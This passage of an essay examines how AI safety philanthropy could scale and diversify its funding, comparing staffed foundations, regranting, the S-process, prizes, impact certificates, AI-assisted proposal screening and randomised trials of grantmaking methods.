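The commenter who worried about grant advisers proposed several safeguards for recipients. Groups could publish what share of their budgets comes from people who work at AI companies or hold much of their wealth in them, and limit that share. The most sensitive groups could refuse large gifts from such people. Other donors could give these groups several years of money in advance, with some protection against a funder who declines to renew because of an unwelcome finding. They could also pay for work that challenges the new donors' views.

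For most organisations, it makes sense to limit the share of the budget that comes from AI-company shareholders. A group that gets a fifth of its budget from them can survive losing it. Evaluators who judge a company's models have good reason to refuse its shareholders' money entirely, but each refusal makes them more dependent on their remaining donors, the largest of which is Coefficient. Payment in advance reduces both kinds of dependence, because a funder can't threaten to withhold money it has already given.

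## Which methods can handle large sums and sensitive work

Spreading money across more funders takes more people who can judge grants, and rough estimates from early 2026 suggest that only 30 to 60 people investigate AI safety grants full time. A method that works well with $5 million a year may fail with $1 billion. Some projects also need secrecy, special legal arrangements or protection against serious mistakes.

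### How much money one grantmaker can handle

Manifund counted the equivalent of 109 full-time staff at eleven AI safety funders in mid-2026. Its figure is probably higher because it includes managers and others who don't investigate grants. The table shows the 2026 forecasts given earlier divided by these staff numbers.

| Funder | Staff | Expected in 2026 | Per staff member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 70 | $1B | $14M |
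| Longview Philanthropy | 13 | $200M | $15M |
| Macroscopic | 8 | $100M | $13M |
| OpenAI Foundation | 2 | $250M | $125M |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 1 | $40M | $40M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | 8 | $64M | $8M |
| Manifund | 1 | $8M | $8M |

The last two rows leave out SFF's recommenders and Manifund's regrantors, who do most of the choosing.

Some of Coefficient's staff handle far more money than its average. In 2025, three investigators on the technical safety team handled over $140 million, or about $47 million each. The team had tripled in size within a year, and its grants had grown from $40 million. Staff thought each dollar still did about as much good as before. That suggests the team had lacked staff more than good projects, though the staff were judging their own work.

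Coefficient's hiring post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, says a new grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year. At that rate, giving away another $1.3 billion a year would take about 43 more people. Coefficient often hires fewer people than planned, and it can take on only so many junior staff before it needs more experienced managers. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* warns that much of the new money might take years to reach projects, though Coefficient is 80,000 Hours' main funder and both want to attract applicants.

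Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and has been an SFF recommender, doubted the shortage was so severe. He named five organisations he thought could each use another $10 million, and pointed out that SFF's temporary recommenders move millions after a month or two of work. Coefficient's Luke Muehlhauser replied that some of these groups want money from other funders, some wouldn't use the extra money well enough to meet Coefficient's standard, and some were waiting for staff to look at them. He also said finding a gap in the field and recruiting a founder to fill it takes much longer than answering an application.

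A few people can quickly give large sums to organisations they already know, but starting new organisations takes more staff. A foundation that is short of staff will therefore tend to renew large grants, even if it would prefer to find new groups.

### Regranting and the S-process at $1 billion

Regrantors keep their other jobs, which may ease the staff shortage, but a donor would need 5,000 of them to place $1 billion if each had $200,000, the larger budget in Manifund's 2026 plan. Manifund has had 22 regrantors. A commenter on Coefficient's hiring post extrapolated from older counts that about 1,400 people work full time on AI safety. A Coefficient grantmaker thought this was too low, but even if the true number were 5,000, all of them would have to be regrantors. If half made no grants, as in the early months of the FTX Future Fund's programme, the donor would need 10,000.

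Regranting at that scale would also need a large central staff. Grants in Manifund's 2025 cycle averaged about $13,500, so $1 billion would fund about 74,000 grants at that size. If someone spent an hour checking each one for fraud and legal problems, the checks alone would take about 40 people working full time for a year.

Fewer regrantors would be needed if each had a bigger budget. A hundred regrantors could place $1 billion if each had $10 million, but spending that much well would be close to a full-time job, and each would be doing a program officer's work without colleagues.

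Regranting can grow more easily when the sums are small. Manifund (2024) describes a scheme that gave people $500 each to invest in charitable projects. It received 26 applications in a few days, accepted 24 and distributed about $17,000, including extra money for one especially thoughtful participant. But most projects needed more than $500, and participants had trouble coordinating. A few hundred regrantors with larger budgets could plausibly distribute tens of millions of dollars a year, several times what Manifund handles now.

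The S-process handles more money better than more applications, because recommenders' value functions can extend beyond the planned budget. But recommenders don't always think about sums that large. *SFF is very suboptimal*, a critical post by a recommender in SFF's 2026 round, describes a colleague whose functions implied that no applicant could use more than $1.7 million. The colleague raised some of these limits after the critic objected.

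More applications, however, mean more reading. The 2026 round had about 200 proposals, up from about 120 the year before. SFF told recommenders to expect about 30 hours of work, or nine minutes per proposal, and asked them to form opinions on at least 50. The critic read no application in full, and recommenders often relied on AI summaries. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) liked the process more than the critic did but agreed that it was "clearly breaking down" under the number of applications. He said he would happily have directed far more money than the round had.

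The head of the company that runs SFF's rounds corrected some details and promised to collect feedback. He pointed out that speculators had approved more than $8 million in April and May for groups that couldn't wait. He defended the long application form, which the critic thought deterred good projects, arguing that a shorter one would attract more careless proposals.

### Paying for results

Donors could save grantmakers' time by naming a result and paying whoever achieves it. The best-known way to do this is a prize. The Ansari X Prize offered $10 million for a private spacecraft that could carry three people to space twice within two weeks. Twenty-six teams together spent more than $100 million trying, and one won in 2004. The sponsor didn't have to guess which team was best, but the other 25 spent their money without winning anything. A researcher with no savings can't enter a contest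 that pays only after the work is done.

An advance purchase commitment is a promise to buy a product if it meets a set standard. In 2007, five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to top up the price of pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries, and three vaccines had qualified by 2020. In AI safety, donors could promise to buy secure hardware for verifying international agreements, or audits that meet a published standard. This would help companies that could build the product but doubt anyone would pay for it.

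Retroactive funding doesn't need such a precise target, but someone still has to pay for the work upfront. Impact certificates are meant to solve this by letting investors fund a project in exchange for a tradable claim on any later reward.

Investors will take part only if the rewards for successful projects also cover their losses on failed ones. If a $10,000 project has a one-in-ten chance of success, investors break even on average only if the reward for success is $100,000. If the chance is one in a hundred, the reward must be $1 million. If most of the value in AI safety comes from rare successes, as many funders believe, retroactive funders would have to make payments that look absurdly large compared with what the work cost.

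### The Astral Codex Ten impact market

Alexander and Manifold tried impact certificates in the 2023 forecasting round. Astral Codex Ten's *Impact market mini grants update* explains that the aim was for investors, instead of foundations, to predict which projects would succeed and bear the risk of failure. The organisers promised to spend $20,000 to $40,000 on successful projects.

According to Astral Codex Ten's *Impact market mini grants results*, investors put $33,220 into 18 projects. Six months later, five judges estimated what each project was worth, and the organisers offered to buy its certificates at the median estimate. At those prices, only one project made its investor a profit. The organisers then raised their offers for two others they especially liked.

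| Project | Investors paid | Investors received |
|---|---|---|
| Course on reasoning and effective altruism at the University of Maryland | $300 | $7,500 |
| OPTIC, a student forecasting tournament (largest investor only) | $3,306 | $6,072 |
| Manifolio, a tool for sizing bets | $4,000 | $6,900 |
| Study of forecasts of long-term effects | $3,000 | $2,000 |

The organisers spent about $31,000 in total. At least $4,300 of this went to founders who had kept shares, so investors as a group lost at least about a fifth of their money.

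The best-funded project got $8,000 to subsidise betting on a prediction market. Nothing went wrong with it, but the judges saw little need for it. Austin Chen, who helped run the trial, wrote in the comments on Astral Codex Ten that a relative of the founder had supplied $7,400 of the money, so the investment is weak evidence of how well outside investors choose.

Investors also passed over the Base Rate Times, a news-style site for forecasts, because its founder had valued it at $20,000. He built it with his own money, and the judges later thought it was worth $6,000. An ordinary grantmaker could have paid what it cost to build.

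A project on funding journalism in India was still unfinished when it was judged, so the judges had to predict how it would turn out. Certificates were supposed to leave that prediction to investors. One judge thought the project was worth $50,000, but the median estimate was $1,000. Alexander offered to let its backers give up the $1,000 and return later for up to $10,000 if it succeeded. Judges would often face the same problem with alignment theory, and it would last much longer.

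Alexander gave the trial 4 out of 10 and Chen gave it 6. Chen concluded that an organisation studying early projects closely may choose better than a market. The trial was too small to settle this, and investors effectively had only one buyer. Commenters suggested that several buyers with different tastes would make investing less risky, since a project could still sell if one buyer disliked it.

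The next attempt had five potential buyers, including SFF and the Long-Term Future Fund. Investors put about $50,000 into 12 projects, while Alexander's grants programme gave $1.35 million directly to 33 others. The market offered only projects that hadn't won a direct grant, so it started with weaker candidates. In a third market, for projects connected to Manifold, the best work had received no investment beforehand, so Manifund concluded that a plain prize would have worked as well. By spring 2024, Manifund still hadn't found a case where certificates led to better funding decisions.

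### What an alignment prize could specify

Prizes work best when judges can check the result without predicting its importance. A sponsor could publish a mathematical statement about a training method and pay for a proof that a computer can verify. The sponsor could also pay for an independent attempt to reproduce an important experiment, whether or not the original result held up. Or it could hide harmful behaviour in several AI models and reward a method that finds it in models the entrants have never seen, without too many false alarms.

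Each of these tests covers only part of what the field wants to know. A correct proof may rest on assumptions that no real system meets, and a method that finds behaviour planted in a model may miss behaviour that arises naturally. Sponsors can't yet write a reliable test for whether a much more capable future model will act as people intend, though that is the result they would most like to pay for.

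A prize has the same problems as expert review when judges have to assess ideas. Open Philanthropy (2023) planned to award $225,000 to six essays that might change its views on AI timelines and risk. When it announced the winners, it said it could easily imagine another panel reasonably choosing different ones.

### AI systems that screen proposals

Funders could also use AI to save grantmakers' time. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports that the programme funded 42 of 654 applications and turned some down because it couldn't evaluate them in enough depth.

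The most encouraging test on real grant decisions comes from Stanford Impact Labs, a Stanford University programme that funds work on social problems. Its *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* describes a system in which AI agents research each proposal, then rank the proposals using more than a thousand pairwise comparisons. On over 200 past applications, the system picked out those that later won funding about as well as the programme's general reviewers did. In the 2025–26 round, staff ran it alongside their normal process. It took two days and cost about $200, compared with $3,000 for the human reviewers, and it identified points about borderline proposals that people had missed.

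The programme used its own funding decisions as the standard, so the test shows that the system can imitate those decisions, not that they were good. If the agents could find recent information about past applicants, they might also have recognised projects that had already won money.

*Recall, Risk, and Governance in Automated Proposal Screening for Research Funding* (2026) reports a larger test, which compared automated screening with a committee's decisions on 959 proposals to a national programme. A language model excluded more than half of the proposals that the committee selected. The committee may have been wrong about some of them, but given this result, no funder should let a system reject applicants on its own.

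The "la Caixa" Foundation in Spain has tried a more cautious approach. *AI-assisted pre-screening of biomedical research proposals* (2024) describes a pilot in which an algorithm flags immature proposals for a human overseer to consider removing. According to *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026), the foundation now uses language models this way, with a quick human check to catch mistakes. An AI safety funder could also have people read a random sample of the lowest-ranked proposals. If the sample contained many good ones, the funder would know that the screen was failing.

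Evidence from other tasks is less useful. An AI system that does well in forecasting contests may be good at weighing evidence, but contest questions have clear answers within months, while nobody may ever know what a grant prevented.

Applicants use AI too, which makes written proposals less informative. *When AI turns grant evaluation into a lottery* (Bulla and Mikula, 2026) reports that only about 5% of proposals in its data now score below 70% for quality, compared with about 20% in earlier years. Bulla and Mikula think that, because of AI, how well a proposal reads no longer indicates how good the science is.

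AI writing may also make proposals more alike. Researchers at Northwestern University analysed 5,700 confidential proposals and 131,000 awards from two American science agencies, and found that proposals with more signs of AI writing were closer to recently funded work, according to Times Higher Education's *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (2026). Northwestern University's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants, study finds* (2026) adds that these proposals were also more likely to win money from the National Institutes of Health. If AI reviewers share that preference, unusual ideas could be at a disadvantage both when proposals are written and when they are reviewed.

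For now, AI safety funders have good reason to use AI to summarise proposals, find related work and suggest questions for applicants. They should be more careful with proposals that criticise AI companies or contain private information, since the proposal might be about the company that runs the model.

### A first grant to an unknown researcher

Regranting fits this case best, because a supervisor or collaborator may know how well the researcher works, and a bad grant would do little harm if the research itself isn't dangerous. A prize would pay the researcher too late, and a full foundation investigation could cost more than the grant.

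A central funder can also back unproven people. In 2019, Coefficient gave $250,000 to the student-run programme that became MATS, whose first cohort had five fellows. But Coefficient's staff now also consider $100 million grants, which can leave them less time for small ones.

Larger funders could encourage early grants by repaying the people who made them. A commenter on Manifund's post about Timaeus proposed that if a small fund gives a project $50,000 and Coefficient later gives it $500,000, the small fund should get its $50,000 back out of the later grant. A small fund that expected Coefficient to fund the project would then gain by giving first instead of holding back. *Lightcone Commons* has a similar rule for people who make immediate grants, as SFF does for its speculators.

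As with Speculation Grants, repayment would favour projects that larger funders are likely to approve, so regrantors would still need some money to spend on other projects without expecting repayment. Researchers who don't know a regrantor also need a small open call they can apply to, with a short form and perhaps a lottery among the acceptable applications.

### A laboratory that needs $50 million

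A central funder is the natural choice for grants as large as $50 million. Giving a laboratory that much would take 250 regrantors with $200,000 each, all choosing the same laboratory. SFF would have to spend about four-fifths of its 2026 main round on that one recipient. Coefficient regularly makes grants of this size, including to organizations that aren't laboratories. It gave Kairos, which recruits and trains people for AI safety work, $50 million for two years.

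Several wealthy donors could do the same and split the cost through Lightcone Commons. Each must approve the final list of grants and then pay within two months, or the platform bars them from future rounds. This makes their promises more believable to someone deciding whether to leave a good job. They would still need a specialist who could spend weeks on the case, because having more donors doesn't give the group the knowledge to assess it.

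It would probably be best for one central funder to lead the investigation and a second, independently funded organisation to review it and pay a substantial share. The second funder could catch a mistake before the laboratory hired dozens of people, and the laboratory would be less exposed if either funder left. The funders could also pay in stages, as Coefficient does with Resolution.

### Lobbying and confidential work

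American law restricts which donors can pay for political work. An ordinary charity, or 501(c)(3), can do only limited lobbying and can't support candidates. A social welfare organisation, or 501(c)(4), can lobby much more freely, but its donors generally can't deduct their gifts. Private foundations such as Good Ventures face tighter limits than ordinary charities and pay a tax on grants meant for lobbying.

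Individuals giving after-tax money are therefore the best source of funding for groups that mainly lobby. The new wealth from AI companies will help these groups less than you might expect from its size, because employees generally can't fund them with shares they have put into donor-advised funds. Shareholders who give directly may also be funding campaigns on laws that affect their own company.

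These donors still need someone to investigate the groups. A professional adviser can do this for several donors without holding their money. Lightcone Commons can arrange grants to 501(c)(4) organisations, companies and individuals, and each funder can exclude types of recipient it can't legally support.

Confidential work calls for few decision-makers. If each person who knows about a project has a 2% chance of accidentally revealing something, two people create a risk of about 4%, and twelve create a risk of about 22%. The S-process in its usual form is therefore a poor fit, and *SFF is very suboptimal* complains that recommenders can't make private grants. Manifund is also a poor fit because its listings are public. Lightcone Commons lets evaluators show an assessment to only some funders, which is a reasonable compromise, though a program officer working with one approver is safer.

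Keeping a plan secret also excludes people who might have noticed a problem with it, so the funder could show it to one outside specialist who has no stake in it.

### Projects that could do harm

The unilateralist's curse is most serious for sensitive projects, so they need approval from several people. A foundation can require this for its own grants but can't stop anyone else from funding them. Lightcone Commons deliberately gives funders no way to block each other's grants, because it wants people with conflicting worldviews to use the platform. This helps unpopular projects get funded, but it also means one funder can support a dangerous project over everyone else's objections.

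Shared warnings are a better first step than giving every funder a veto. When a funder turns down a project because it might do serious harm, it could tell other funders why and let the applicant respond. A funder that still wanted to support the project would need a second approval from someone outside its own organisation. A veto would be too restrictive, because the most cautious funder could stop any project, and people who disliked a rival's strategy could call it harmful.

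A funder that warns another about a project must give its reason. In his reply to Alexander, Muehlhauser said he knew of specific information that made him pessimistic about some of SFF's grantees, and wondered whether grantmakers with more time and context would have made the same choices. Another commenter suggested that Coefficient tell SFF why it hadn't fully funded particular applicants. Without the reason, SFF can't tell whether Coefficient found a danger or was just short of staff, and it could copy a rejection that had nothing to do with the project's merits.

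Impact certificates are particularly unsuitable for these projects. Suppose a project has an even chance of doing $1 million worth of good or $2 million worth of harm, for an average of $500,000 of harm. An investor who puts in $300,000 can sell a success for $1 million and owes nothing after a failure, so she would receive $500,000 on average, a profit of $200,000. Buyers could prevent this by refusing to pay for a project that was too dangerous when it started, even if it turned out well. They would have to announce this rule in advance and follow it.

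### How to compare the methods directly

A funder could randomly assign each applicant in a pool to a method, such as program officers, regrantors or the S-process. Each method would have the same amount of money per applicant. Years later, judges who didn't know which method had chosen a project would score its results, including any harm.

The number of grants needed depends on what the judges look for. In the earlier example, great successes make up 1% of grants under one method and 2% under another. A funder would need about 2,300 grants per method to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard. The funders with published counts made about 500 grants in total in 2025, so the test would require about nine years of their grants at that rate.

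A broader measure, the share of grants that judges think were clearly worth the money, would make the test feasible. If that share were 30% for one method and 50% for another, about 90 grants per method would be enough to detect the difference. At $50,000 per grant, the test would cost about $9 million, less than 1% of what Coefficient expects to give in 2026. It could miss the rare successes that matter most, but it would show whether one method wasted much more money than another.

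The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project shows that there are enough applications to compare two grantmaking methods. It received more than 800 in its first round, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. Sixty grants split between two methods would be too few, but three or four such rounds would be enough.

A funder could also use both methods to judge every application, as in the Volkswagen Foundation's trial. It would fund the projects chosen under both methods, then draw lots among those chosen under only one. Comparing the draw's winners with its losers would help show what the grants changed, as with New Zealand's lottery, though the funder would have to check whether anyone else had funded the losers.

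These designs test how well people choose among applicants, but not how well they find projects that never apply. To test that, a donor could give program officers and regrantors equal budgets and let each group search for its own projects. The donor would have to count staff time as well as grant money, since most of the work is searching.

Renganathan, Mumtaz and Nagaraj, in *Silicon Reviewers*, object that experiments on live funding are expensive and ethically difficult. They propose testing new rules on AI agents trained to imitate past reviewers. This could cheaply show how a rule would change the list of winners, but not whether the new winners would do better work, because most of the projects that past reviewers rejected have no results to examine.

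The ethical problem is smaller when a funder has more acceptable proposals than it can support, since it must reject some anyway. The funder could keep dangerous projects and very large grants out of the experiment. Hiding which method chose a project will be difficult in a field where people know one another, so some judges should come from outside it. The funder should also publish the scoring rules before making grants, so that nobody can choose a measure of success afterwards that favours one method.
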